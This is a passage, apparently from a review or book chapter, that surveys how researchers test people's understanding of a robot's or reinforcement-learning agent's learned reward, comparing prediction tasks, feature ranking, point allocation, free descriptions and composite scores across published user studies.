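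Participants gave the optimal path in 86% of the easy tests, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. Their confidence also fell as difficulty rose, although the correlation was modest (−0.36). A score of 70% is therefore weak evidence of how well someone understands a robot unless we know how difficult the tests were. Lee's thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), keeps this measure of difficulty and also describes a cruder one, based only on how much the correct path reveals about the reward, regardless of what the person believes.

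The choice of test items can even change which way of teaching looks better. Lee and colleagues compared demonstrations chosen with a model of what participants already believed with demonstrations chosen by a simpler method. The simpler method led to better predictions on easy tests (90% versus 83%), but the belief-based method did better on hard tests (44% versus 37%). Across all tests, the two methods did not differ significantly.

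### How predictions vary with the situation

In their 2017 work on communicating objectives, Huang and colleagues tested whether people could recognize a simulated car's driving style. They didn't think they could ask people to write down the weights in the car's objective. Asking people to drive as the car would had a problem too, because people find it easier to drive like themselves than like someone else. So they showed each participant four trajectories in a new traffic situation and asked which best matched the car's style.

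The car's reward had five features, including distance to the other car, changes of speed and progress towards its goal. Participants first watched examples of the car on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. The test covered six situations, two each for merging, getting past a car in front and dealing with a tailgater. In each situation, two of the four options followed one strategy, such as speeding up to merge ahead of the other vehicle, and two followed the alternative, such as slowing down to merge behind it. Participants therefore had to recognize both the strategy and how the car would carry it out.

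Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each trajectory matched the car's style. The rating counted as a positive score if their choice was correct and a negative score if it was wrong, so a wrong answer scored −7 at full confidence but only −1 at the lowest. Penalizing confident mistakes more heavily seems right for people who will ride in the car. But a group's average can rise because more people answered correctly or merely because those who were wrong became less sure. Blind guessing among four options averages −0.5 at the lowest confidence and −3.5 at the highest.

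The main experiment recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 161 passed an attention check. Participants saw examples chosen in one of six ways. Their scores had almost no correlation with the number of examples (0.03). The best set, which allowed for people's imperfect inferences, led to higher scores than a set that assumed perfect inference (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues also tested examples from random situations on another 28 people, and the best set was not significantly better than these (p = 0.23).

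Scores seemed to depend on which strategies people had seen. People who had seen the car merge behind another vehicle but never ahead of one tended to assume that it always merged behind. In situations where it merged ahead, they did worse than people who had seen neither strategy. A count of helpful examples that accounted for this had a correlation of 0.83 with scores.

That figure is probably too favorable, because Huang and colleagues devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data. They ran a follow-up with 53 people who saw examples of every strategy. Wider coverage improved scores only marginally (they report p = 0.07, although the F statistic printed beside it, 1.82, corresponds to about 0.18). Combining coverage with the best way of choosing examples produced better scores than random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple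 comparisons).

Still, the pattern suggests that people don't rely on weights alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may learn the car's policy directly, or first predict its strategy and then fill in the details. A person who has learned only that "this car merges behind" will predict its behavior well until the traffic changes.

Predictions varied even more in a laboratory experiment reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019). The participants were 124 students at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. They watched a trained agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank sat between four quadrants and had to attack an object in one of them. At each of 14 decision points, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and explained why, then saw what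 it did. Each correct prediction earned one point, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The control group saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw bars showing how much reward of each kind the agent expected from each possible attack, and the fourth saw both. These explanations appeared only after each prediction, so they could help only with later predictions.

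At the end, participants described how the agent made its choices. Those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), but they did not predict consistently better. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without help. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At another, 77% of participants were wrong. Many expected the agent to attack an enemy tank because the tank was weak or threatened an ally, but the agent attacked something else.

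At three decision points, the participants who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. Anderson and colleagues think the extra information overwhelmed the participants who saw both, and participants' comments and the time they took fit this interpretation. Each group had only about 31 people, so the exact order of the groups at any one point is uncertain.

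No group visibly improved over the 14 decisions, but everyone met the same situations in the same order, so harder situations later on could have hidden an improvement. Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging across situations would have cancelled out the differences between explanations. Their results are a good reason to publish scores for each item as well as the total.

### Physical robots and learned policies

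Huang, Lee, Anderson and their colleagues all used simulations, and their participants observed robots they had not taught. Ana taught her robot, so she may assume it learned what she meant to teach. Her predictions may therefore be worse than the participants', even after watching the same behavior.

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) used a physical robot, a Kinova arm in the lobby of a university building that repeatedly tried to place cans of soup on a shelf. The arm ran a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces movements by gradually refining random noise. The researchers asked passersby how useful different kinds of information would be for deciding whether to use the robot, and how they would judge whether it was good enough. The answers show what people want to know about such a robot, but not how well they can predict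 what it will do.

The same arrangement could support a scored test in which passersby predict, before each attempt, whether the can will end up on the shelf. Scoring predictions of the arm's exact path would be too strict, because a diffusion policy can move differently in two identical scenes. Asking how many of the next ten attempts will succeed would avoid this problem, but it would measure beliefs about the robot's competence, not its objective. Questions about the robot's choices, such as which of two cans the arm will reach for or how often it will go around a laptop, would come closer to measuring beliefs about its objective.

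### Correct predictions from wrong beliefs

People can predict correctly for the wrong reasons. If an arm has learned to take the shortest route, and that route always runs along the left side of the table, someone who thinks it has learned to stay on the left will still predict every path correctly.

In the strategy-game experiment, a better general belief about the agent led to a worse prediction at one decision point. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, quotes a control participant who correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, because its health was the lowest. Another participant, who had seen both explanations, thought that the agent attacked enemies with more health, and predicted wrongly. Yet the guide for scoring descriptions gave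 credit for saying that the agent generally preferred healthier enemies.

Some participants wrote what they would do themselves. One explained a prediction with "I'll attack the enemy, not my ally". Such answers are correct whenever the participant and the agent would make the same choice, so they don't show whether the participant understood the agent.

Better test items partly solve this problem. Someone who thinks the arm prefers the left would predict wrongly in a scene where the shortest route runs along the right. Each correct answer to a discriminating item rules out more wrong beliefs. Someone who answers correctly about both path A and the crowded table must think that the distance weight is less than an eighth of the short-path weight, unless she is guessing or has found another rule that happens to fit.

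Some indirect evidence also suggests that people seldom predict well without understanding. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people a social media feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept that they would apply in much the same way themselves. When it didn't, their accuracy was close to chance, so mistaken ideas about an algorithm rarely seem to have produced good predictions. They may do so more often with robots, however, because a robot's features often vary together.

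Narayan's results with simulated robots support the same conclusion. She sorted participants by how they reasoned, and those who inferred the robot's reward from its behavior, much as inverse reinforcement learning does, made the best predictions. This is a correlation, and people who reason that way may just be better at puzzles.

A wrong belief that still gives accurate predictions may be good enough for some purposes. Popowski and colleagues point out that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding the refrigeration cycle. But a teacher who wrongly believes that a robot arm's learned objective favors the left might spend her next lesson teaching it to go right.

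### Correct beliefs and wrong predictions

Conversely, people may know the reward and still fail to predict what the robot will do. To predict a whole path, a person has to infer the weights and then use them to find the best route, which is a planning problem. Lee and colleagues note that working out the best behavior from a numerical reward can be hard, especially with many features.

For example, a robot like the one with the skateboard might lose 1 point for each step on foot and 0.4 for each step on the board (these numbers are invented). If its destination is 8 steps away, it would lose 8 points by walking there. Fetching the board takes 3 steps, picking it up loses 1 point, and the ride from there takes 9 steps, for a total loss of 3 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6 points, so the robot will fetch the board. But a person who knows the reward perfectly and miscounts the ride as 11 steps will calculate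 a loss of 8.4 points and wrongly predict that the robot will walk.

A test can reduce this problem by showing people complete paths to choose from, as Huang and colleagues did, so that people only have to compare paths instead of finding them. People can also predict poorly for reasons other than poor planning. The pairs of posts that Popowski and colleagues used required no planning over several steps, yet people did little better than chance with many of the algorithms. Even a simple count of certain terms could be hard to predict.

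It is harder to say how much planning contributed to Lee and colleagues' results. Their measure of difficulty depends only on beliefs about the weights, and accuracy fell as difficulty rose, which suggests that wrong weights caused many of the errors. But the hard layouts may also have been harder to plan in. Even in the easy tests, participants missed the best path 14% of the time, and some of those errors were probably planning mistakes. A comparison group that is told the weights and takes the same test would help settle the question, because its mistakes could not come from inferring the wrong weights.

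Scoring answers by regret would also help. A path that wastes one move would lose only a little credit, whereas under the all-or-nothing score it counts the same as a path through every patch of mud.

These remedies have a limit. Suppose two paths' features differ by Δ, the learned weights are w, and a person believes they are b. If she favors the wrong path, w · Δ and b · Δ must have opposite signs, and it follows that

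|w · Δ| ≤ ‖w − b‖ × ‖Δ‖

The left side is the gap between the two paths' true rewards. The right side is the size of her error multiplied by the distance between the paths' features. Ben's error is 0.14, and the features of the two paths at the crowded table are 0.81 apart. An item with paths that far apart can reveal his error only if their true rewards differ by no more than about 0.11, and the gap at the crowded table is 0.04. At the same distance, Ana's error of 0.51 can show up when the gap is as large as 0.41.

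Small mistakes about the weights therefore show up only when two paths are almost equally good, which is also when someone who knows the weights is most likely to pick the wrong one. Huang and colleagues avoided near-ties by requiring the wrong options to score below a set threshold. This makes the test fairer to people who plan only roughly, but less likely to catch a mistake as small as Ben's. Asking him how important he thinks the laptop is in the arm's objective may be easier.

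## Asking directly what the robot values

The crowded table revealed Ben's small mistake about the laptop only because its two routes were almost equally good. A researcher can find the mistake without a scene like that by asking Ben how much the laptop counts. If he divides 100 points among the features according to how he thinks the arm weighs them, he gives the laptop 10 points, but the correct number is 0.

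Direct questions come in several formats. People can select from a list the features they think are in the robot's objective, rank the features, or give each one a weight. They can also choose the robot's goal from several descriptions, which is called goal identification, or describe the objective in their own words. The format can affect whether the same belief is scored as correct.

### One belief, several answers

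| Question | Correct answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features count at all? | Upright, short path | All three | All three |
| Which two count most? | Upright, short path | Upright, distance | Upright, short path |
| Rank the features | Upright, short path, distance | Upright, distance, short path | Upright, short path, distance |
| Divide 100 points (upright / distance / short path) | 60 / 0 / 40 | 50 / 40 / 10 | 50 / 10 / 40 |

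Ana and Ben score the same when asked which features matter to the robot at all, because both think the laptop matters. Asking for the top two features distinguishes them, but it makes Ben's belief look perfect.

A researcher can score the rankings by applying Kendall's tau to pairs of features. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses the same statistic on pairs of trajectories. Ana correctly puts upright above the other two features but wrongly puts distance above short path. She has two pairs right and one wrong, so she scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Ben gets all three pairs right and scores 1. Random rankings average 0, but half of the possible rankings of three features score 0.33 or more, so Ana's score is hardly evidence that she knows anything about the arm.

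Points also measure how large a mistake is. Ana has 40 of her 100 points on the wrong features and Ben has 10. Someone who knows nothing and splits the points evenly misplaces 33, fewer than Ana, whose one mistake is large. Ana still scores higher on ranking because most of her order is right, while an even split puts no pair in order and scores 0.

In goal identification, the result depends on which descriptions people can choose from. Ana would reject the correct description, "keep the cup level and take a short route", if she could choose "keep the cup level and stay away from the laptop" instead. If the only alternative were "move as fast as possible, even if the cup tilts", she would probably pick the correct one.

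### Selecting what matters most

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) used a selection question to compare ways of explaining game-playing agents. They trained three simulated agents to play Pacman. One earned the most for eating blue ghosts, another earned points only for power pills, which turn the ghosts blue, and the third earned a point for every step it stayed alive. Participants saw five moments from each agent's play and the action it chose in each. They then selected up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy from this list: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. An answer earned one point if it contained the correct object and no other except Pacman, so the maximum over three agents was 3.

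The study analyzed data from 81 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. The 30 who saw only the agents' play averaged 0.8. The others could also see an altered version of each screen, meant to show what would have made the agent act differently, such as the absence of a ghost. The 28 people given altered screens from an older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 given screens from Huber and colleagues' own method averaged 1.65, although only about half of the screens from Huber and colleagues' method changed the agent's action.

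The score of 0.8 is only a little above guessing, since picking one object at random from the five other than Pacman would average 0.6. The improvement to 1.65 was significant (p = 0.001), but it may be somewhat inflated because Huber and colleagues excluded anyone who never looked at the altered screens. That rule could not remove inattentive people from the group that was shown no altered screens. All 30 recruits in that group stayed in the analysis, compared with 23 of 30 in the best-scoring group.

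All-or-nothing scoring also gave no credit for some sensible answers. The agent that hunted blue ghosts had to eat power pills first, so a participant who selected both objects understood its strategy fairly well but scored zero. For the agent rewarded for staying alive, the correct answer was ghosts, which it avoided, so the question was about what guided each agent's play and only indirectly about what earned it reward.

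### Ranking features and dividing points

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed participants pairs of reward sources and asked which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. The agents were again simulated. Online, 127 people judged four agents that drove on a highway, and 159 judged three that played Pacman. Some participants watched short videos of an agent. Others saw still images with bars that divided the reward the agent expected from an action into its sources, such as speeding up or changing lanes. In both environments, people who saw the bars got significantly more comparisons right. Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have suited this task too well, since they come close to displaying the answer.

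Finer distinctions were hard even with the bars. One driving agent earned a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. In the two groups that saw only videos, 18% and 26% of people recognized that speeding up was the higher priority, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. In the two groups with bars, 44% and 55% did. Perhaps the videos misled people because a fast car has to change lanes to overtake, which can look like a preference for changing lanes. Each group had roughly 30 people, so these percentages are imprecise.

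Dividing points requires more detail than ranking. In Yuan and colleagues' scouting game, student players set four sliders every two rounds to estimate how the scouts currently weighted the four goals. The sliders always added up to 100%, so when a player moved one, the others shifted in proportion unless she had locked them. This kept all answers on the same scale, but it could also leave a slider at a value the player never chose.

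Yuan and colleagues converted these percentages into rankings and scored them with Kendall's tau against the scouts' estimates at the time. The players who got no explanations did not improve over the game, but two other groups of 45 did. One saw a sentence about the main benefit of each proposal. The other also saw the proposal's drawbacks and how the scouts' weights had changed. From the halfway point on, the group with fuller explanations ranked the scouts' goals more accurately than either other group. The group with brief explanations did better than the group with none only at the end (p = 0.026).

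Scoring only the order of the goals discards much of what the sliders recorded. In four of the seven sets of values that the game assigned to players, one goal dominated. Suppose the scouts have learned such a set, and a player knows which goal dominates but reverses the order of the three minor ones. She has three pairs right and three wrong, so her tau is 0, the average for random guessing. Her percentages might still be almost exactly right, because the minor weights are all small. Yuan and colleagues also removed 13 of 148 players because the alignment scores in their games were unusually high or low, which is risky when those scores are the outcome being studied.

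### Describing the objective in one's own words

Any list of features gives people part of the answer. Ana may never have considered whether the arm prefers short paths until she reads about them in a question. Sanneman and Shah propose including features the robot doesn't use, so that selecting everything lowers a person's score. Huber and colleagues' list included cherries, which were not the correct answer for any agent. False options make guessing harder, but people can still recognize the true features on the list. The four goals in Yuan and colleagues' game were part of its rules, so players only had to work out how much each one counted.

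Free description avoids the list. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, used it with a small physical robot on tracks. The robot followed a plan its programmers had written, so its objective was programmed, not learned. Its task was to search a space for people. Six drives, each with its own priority, controlled its behavior. They included avoiding obstacles, checking whether a warm object was a person, and sleeping to save its battery.

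Participants explained what the robot was doing, why it stopped, why its lights flashed, and what the person with it was doing. Half of them could also see a live diagram of the robot's plan that highlighted the active drive. One researcher, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy.

| | Participants | Average score without the diagram | Average score with the diagram |
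|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | 45 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Live at a science center | 55 | 1.89 | 3.52 |

The differences were significant in both experiments (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). Online participants interpreted the question about stopping in different ways, so Wortham and colleagues dropped it, and the online scores are out of 6. They reworded the question and counted it in the live experiment. That should raise the maximum there to 8, but the published table still gives 6, so the two rows may not be directly comparable. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers later had the robot announce its choice of behavior aloud and found a comparable improvement in understanding.

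The wrong answers may be the most useful part of the study. One participant with a science or engineering degree thought the robot was making a 3D map of the area and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another suggested it was looking for certain colors, and a third thought it was trying to work out how to complete an abstract picture nearby. Researchers writing a list of possible goals probably would not have included these. Wortham and colleagues think people without an accurate model of the robot make up a plausible explanation from whatever they see in the room.

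Free description also helps with features that have no everyday name. An engineer may call a feature "jerk", meaning how abruptly acceleration changes, while a passenger says that the car "lurches", and a rater can match the two. A neural reward may have no distinct features to match with people's descriptions. Sanneman and Shah suggest explaining such rewards through concepts people know, with an estimate of how much each concept counts. A researcher could also test people by asking them to rank or weight those concepts, but would then be scoring the answers against an approximation, as with the decision tree. Goal identification needs only a description of the overall aim, so it can work without a name for every feature. Huber and colleagues avoided the naming problem by asking about objects visible on the screen.

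Omissions from a free description are ambiguous. If Ben describes the arm without mentioning the laptop, he may have realized that the robot gives it no weight, or he may have forgotten about it. Sanneman and Shah have raters turn each description into a set of features and a set of comparisons, such as "upright counts more than short path", and then score how much these overlap with the robot's. Raters still have nothing to compare for a feature that a person doesn't mention. Asking for a description first and showing the list afterwards would reveal what Ben thinks about the laptop without prompting his first answer.

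### What "important" means

An engineer who says that one feature is more important than another may mean that it has a larger weight. Other people may mean that it makes more difference to what the robot does. The two meanings can give very different answers, and it seems largely untested whether most people use the second.

The coffee arm's largest weight, 0.6, is on keeping the cup upright. But the cup stayed equally upright on the detour and the straight line, so this feature did not affect the arm's choice between them. That choice depended entirely on the short-path feature, so an observer might rank short path first, upright second and distance last. Her ranking fits the arm's behavior well, but its tau against the weights is 0.33, the same as Ana's.

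Septon and colleagues ran into this problem when they decided which answers to count as correct. One of their Pacman agents earned 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers watched the agent play several full games, checked how much reward it expected from each source, and set the correct order as normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts. Anyone who had known the reward values and ranked the three by them would have got every pair wrong, for a tau of −1.

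Weights also depend on units, so ranking them makes sense only if the features share a scale. If the arm measured uprightness from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the weight on uprightness would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.006 to produce the same behavior, and upright would drop below short path in the ranking.

More careful wording can remove much of the ambiguity. A researcher might ask, "If the arm could raise just one of these from its worst level to its best, which would it choose?" If the features are on a common scale, the answer is always the one with the largest weight. The same wording works for rankings, and people dividing points can assign them according to the value of each such improvement. In a free description, people use whatever meaning comes naturally, so a rater has to decide what "it mostly cares about speed" implies about the weights. Goal descriptions have the same problem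 unless they state the trade-off, such as how much farther the arm will travel to stay away from the laptop.

### What the robot ought to value

People may also answer with what the robot ought to value. Ana would do this if she gave the weights she meant to teach. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) suspect that people similarly prefer to believe that a Pacman agent was trying to survive rather than to lose a life, but they did not test this.

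Some participants in Septon and colleagues' study may also have been repeating their instructions, which said that Pacman's goal was to eat as many normal pills as possible. When the agent preferred blue ghosts, only 12% to 31% of participants, depending on the group, said that it put ghosts ahead of normal pills. But the agent's preference was slight, and the instructions also said that ghosts were worth far more points, so the low percentages have other possible explanations.

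The risk is greater in Yuan and colleagues' game, because each player was told what the scouts should value, and those values stayed on the screen throughout. A player who knew nothing about the scouts could copy the displayed values onto the sliders, and her score would equal the scouts' own accuracy. Measured by tau, that accuracy was 0.2 in the group without explanations, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Copying would therefore have scored higher in the groups with explanations, even if the explanations taught players nothing about the scouts.

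Copying accounts less convincingly for the difference between players who received brief explanations and those who received full ones. The scouts learned about equally well in those two groups, but players with full explanations estimated the scouts' values more accurately in the second half of the game (p between 0.019 and 0.031). This comparison is therefore the better evidence that explanations improved players' beliefs about the scouts.

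No format prevents people from answering with their own wishes. With rankings or points, a researcher can measure the problem by asking Ana to answer twice, for example by dividing the points once for what she wants and once for what she thinks the arm has learned. If both answers are 50, 40 and 10, and the arm has learned 60, 0 and 40, she is probably describing her own wishes. With a selection question, the two answers might match only because the format is so coarse. A goal identification question can test for the problem by including the teacher's intended goal among the wrong options, and a free description may reveal Ana's reasoning if she writes that the arm avoids the laptop "because I showed it how".

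### Stating the weights and using them

Direct questions do not require people to plan, so the person who miscounts the skateboard ride can still state the penalties correctly. These questions can also expose some wrong beliefs that people's predictions do not reveal. For example, someone who thinks the arm's objective favors the left side of the table will say so if a researcher asks.

But people who can name what a robot values can't necessarily use that knowledge. After the selection question, Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two agents should play on their behalf to score more points, and which to survive longer. The groups that had identified the important objects more accurately chose no better than the group without explanations. Part of the difficulty was the game itself, in which the agent trained to stay alive lasted 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points,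 while the agent that hunted blue ghosts lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. According to Huber and colleagues, people often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more.

Sanneman and Shah have the same concern about people who know the weights, and the gap between descriptions and predictions in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game is consistent with it. A correct ranking may also contain too little information to make a prediction. Ben ranks the arm's features perfectly, but to predict its route at the crowded table he would have to know that the laptop counts for less than an eighth as much as a short path, which he can't work out from the ranking.

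## Combining several tests and checking that their scores are reliable

How well Ben seems to understand the arm depends on which question a researcher asks him. The field had no standard way to assess people's understanding of a reward, so in a 2021 paper on explaining rewards, Sanneman and Shah proposed giving each person four different tests and comparing the results. They and a colleague later tried tests of this kind on people.

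### Four tests of the same belief

For free response, H is the set of features and comparisons that raters find in a person's description of how the robot makes decisions, and R is the same kind of set for the robot:

free response = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

The numerator counts the items in both sets, and the denominator counts the items in at least one. Suppose Ana writes, "Mostly it keeps the cup level, and it stays away from my laptop." Her set contains upright, distance, and the comparison upright > distance. The arm's set contains upright, short path, and upright > short path. The two sets share one of five distinct items, so she scores 0.2. Ben writes, "It keeps the cup level and takes the short way," without ranking the two. His set shares two of three distinct items with the arm's, so he scores 0.67.

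Feature sub-selection uses the same formula, but people choose features from a list and give each one a relative weight. Ana selects all three features, and her weights imply three comparisons: upright > distance, upright > short path, and distance > short path. Three of these six items match the arm's (upright, short path, and upright > short path), so she scores 3/6, or 0.5.

Ben also scores 0.5, because he lists six items and shares the same three with the arm. Someone who selects everything and weights it equally gets 0.5 as well, because she makes no comparisons and shares two items out of four. These people get the same score because the arm's set leaves out comparisons with distance from the laptop, which the arm ignores. Sanneman and Shah's definition doesn't specify whether to count such comparisons, but counting them seems better. If the arm's set also includes upright > distance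 and short path > distance, Ana scores 0.57, Ben 0.83, and the person with equal weights 0.33.

Preference elicitation shows people several trajectories and asks them to select the best one under the robot's reward. The score is the share of questions they get right:

preference elicitation = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|

Here q_H is the set of the person's answers and q_R is the set of correct answers. Sanneman and Shah planned to choose the questions with a method robots use to query people, which favors questions whose answers should reveal the most about the weights. On the three pairs of paths used earlier to show how items differ in difficulty, Ana gets one right and Ben gets two, so they score 0.33 and 0.67.

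Best demonstration asks the person to produce the best trajectory herself:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ\*)

The score is 1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ_H))/R(ξ\*), where R is the robot's reward, ξ\* is the best trajectory under that reward, and ξ_H is the person's trajectory. The numerator is the person's regret, and the score equals their relative reward. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between path A, the arm's best path with a reward of 0.90, and path B, with a reward of 0.70. Ana demonstrates B and scores 1 − (0.90 − 0.70)/0.90, or about 0.78. Ben demonstrates A and scores 1.

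| Test | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Feature sub-selection | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Preference elicitation | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Best demonstration | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Feature composite (top two rows added) | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| Policy composite (next two rows added) | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| Overall composite | 1.81 | 2.83 |

Sanneman and Shah also propose the composites, which give all four tests equal weight because each score has a maximum of 1. But the same score can mean different things on different tests. For example, Ana's highest score is for best demonstration, even though she chose the worse of only two paths.

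The best-demonstration formula also fails when rewards are negative. The robot with the skateboard loses 7.6 points if it fetches the board and 8 if it walks. A person who wrongly demonstrates walking scores 1 − (−7.6 + 8)/(−7.6), or 1.05, while the best path scores only 1. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) avoids this problem by dividing the regret by the difference between the best and worst possible rewards, so the worst trajectory always scores 0 and the best always scores 1. If A and B are the only paths, Ana now scores 0. If the arm could also take a hurried route worth 0.54, she scores 0.44 for the same demonstration. A researcher who compares scores from different scenes therefore has to check how bad the worst path was in each.

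### Feature alignment and policy alignment

Adding up the four scores makes sense only if the tests measure the same thing. In *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, Sanneman and Shah (2023) examined this through an experiment with human participants, followed by a factor analysis.

Factor analysis starts with the correlations between scores. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, both tests may reflect the same underlying factor. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. When the factors are uncorrelated, squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains. For example, a factor explains 81% of the variation in a test with a loading of 0.9, but only 36% if the loading is 0.6.

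The analysis found two components. Sanneman's thesis, which also reports the analysis, calls them feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how similar a person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behavior is. These components match the feature and policy composites that Sanneman and Shah proposed in 2021, before they had any data, so the result is more convincing than a grouping devised afterwards.

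The two components might reflect two kinds of knowledge or only the format of the answers, since people answer the feature tests with words or numbers and the policy tests with paths. Someone who is good at grid puzzles will do well on both policy tests whatever she thinks the robot values. Pairs of paths that isolate one trade-off, such as A and B, could help to distinguish these explanations, because they test knowledge of weights in the format of a policy test. If people's scores on these pairs followed their scores on the feature tests, the components would probably be two kinds of knowledge. If they followed the other path-based scores, format would be the better explanation. Each component also has only two tests, and statisticians usually want at least three.

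The policy tests had weaker loadings than the feature tests. Sanneman and colleagues attributed this to the extra difficulty of turning a reward into a plan. But an unreliable test would also have a weak loading, and a test with only a few questions is often unreliable.

A study that uses one test can support conclusions about only one component of a mental model. The sliders in Yuan and colleagues' scouting game measured feature alignment, so the players who did best with them might not have been any better at predicting what the scouts would propose next. Huang and colleagues measured policy alignment when they asked people to recognize a car's driving style, and their participants could have been quite wrong about the weights. Two studies may therefore disagree about whether an explanation works simply because they used different tests. Anderson and colleagues used both kinds of test in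 their strategy game and found that explanations improved people's descriptions of the agent without consistently improving their predictions.

The overall composite also hides the difference between feature and policy scores. A person with a feature score of 1.8 and a policy score of 0.7 gets the same total, 2.5, as a person with the scores reversed, so it is better to publish the two composites separately.

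### How much explanation people can take in

A set of tests can also show which explanations help people most. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah listed six ways to explain a robot's reward. The robot could show people all its weights, show only the most important ones, or combine features into broader concepts, which they call abstractions. For example, the coffee arm might combine upright and distance into "safety". The robot could also demonstrate its best and worst trajectories, summarize how it acts when a mistake would matter most, or break down the reward it expects from each action. They predicted that explanations based on features would work better in simple settings and explanations based on behavior in complex ones.

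A year later, Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a wide range of explanations in scenarios whose rewards had different numbers of features, using a set of tests of participants' understanding. When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload, meaning the mental effort a task demands compared with what a person has available. Showing people the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features. Abstractions led to better understanding than any other method except showing the reward directly, and in complex scenarios they were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

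This goes against the prediction that behavior would be the better explanation in complex settings, at least when the complexity comes from the number of features. But full or nearly full information about the reward was also associated with a higher workload. Sanneman's thesis reports the same trade-off across experiments that also varied the number of robots and how many tasks people had to do at once. Ana could probably read three weights between carries, but reading thirty would be harder, especially if she also had to watch the cup.

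In 2024, Sanneman and colleagues tried to put numbers on the trade-off. They used the information bottleneck, a mathematical method for compressing information while keeping the part that is useful for a given prediction. In their grid experiment, X is a square on a five-by-five grid, Y is the reward for entering it, and Z is the region that an explanation assigns it to. The method looks for regions that maximize

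I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

I(Y; Z) is the amount of information, in bits, that the region gives about the reward. I(X; Z) is the amount it gives about the exact square, which Sanneman and colleagues call the complexity of the explanation. A map with a single region has a complexity of 0 bits, one with two equal halves has 1 bit, and one with eight equal regions has 3. Raising β penalizes complexity more, so the method merges squares with similar rewards.

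The heat map shows a single value for each region, so it hides the differences between squares in the same region. Sanneman and colleagues measure this loss as distortion, the average squared error when someone uses the map to predict each square's reward. If a region contains one square worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the map shows 0.75 for both, and the distortion is 0.25², or about 0.06. If the squares are worth 1 and −1, the map shows 0 and the distortion is 1.

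Among good maps, the complex ones usually have low distortion, which makes the effects of complexity and distortion hard to separate. Sanneman and colleagues therefore also drew maps that grouped squares by row or column. These could be just as complex as the best maps but contained much less information about the reward. Three ways of drawing the regions and five levels of complexity gave 15 kinds of map for each grid. In one grid, the reward fell steadily with distance from a single square, and in the other it was random.

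The participants came from Prolific, and no robot was involved. Each saw one map for each grid. They ranked parts of the grid by value and marked the path that would collect the most reward, then answered six workload questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. A second experiment replaced the squares with colors, whose rewards depended on how much blue they contained. After exclusions, each experiment had 45 participants.

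| Reward | Ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colors, smooth reward | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colors, uneven reward | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The numbers are rank correlations. People understood less when the map had more distortion, and ranking scores followed distortion more closely than best-demonstration scores did. When each reward was analysed separately, the link between workload and complexity was significant only for the random grid. When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two rewards and allowed for people's different starting levels of workload, the link was significant in both experiments. On the grids, each extra bit of complexity added about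 34 points to a workload of about 80. A designer could use such results to decide how much workload is acceptable, find the matching level of complexity, and choose the map with the least distortion at that level.

The fitted lines give another reason not to add the scores together. For a grid map with no distortion, they predict a ranking score of only 0.35 but a best-demonstration score of 1.02, slightly above the maximum, so the same explanation looks poor or perfect depending on the test.

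### When the explanation contains the answer

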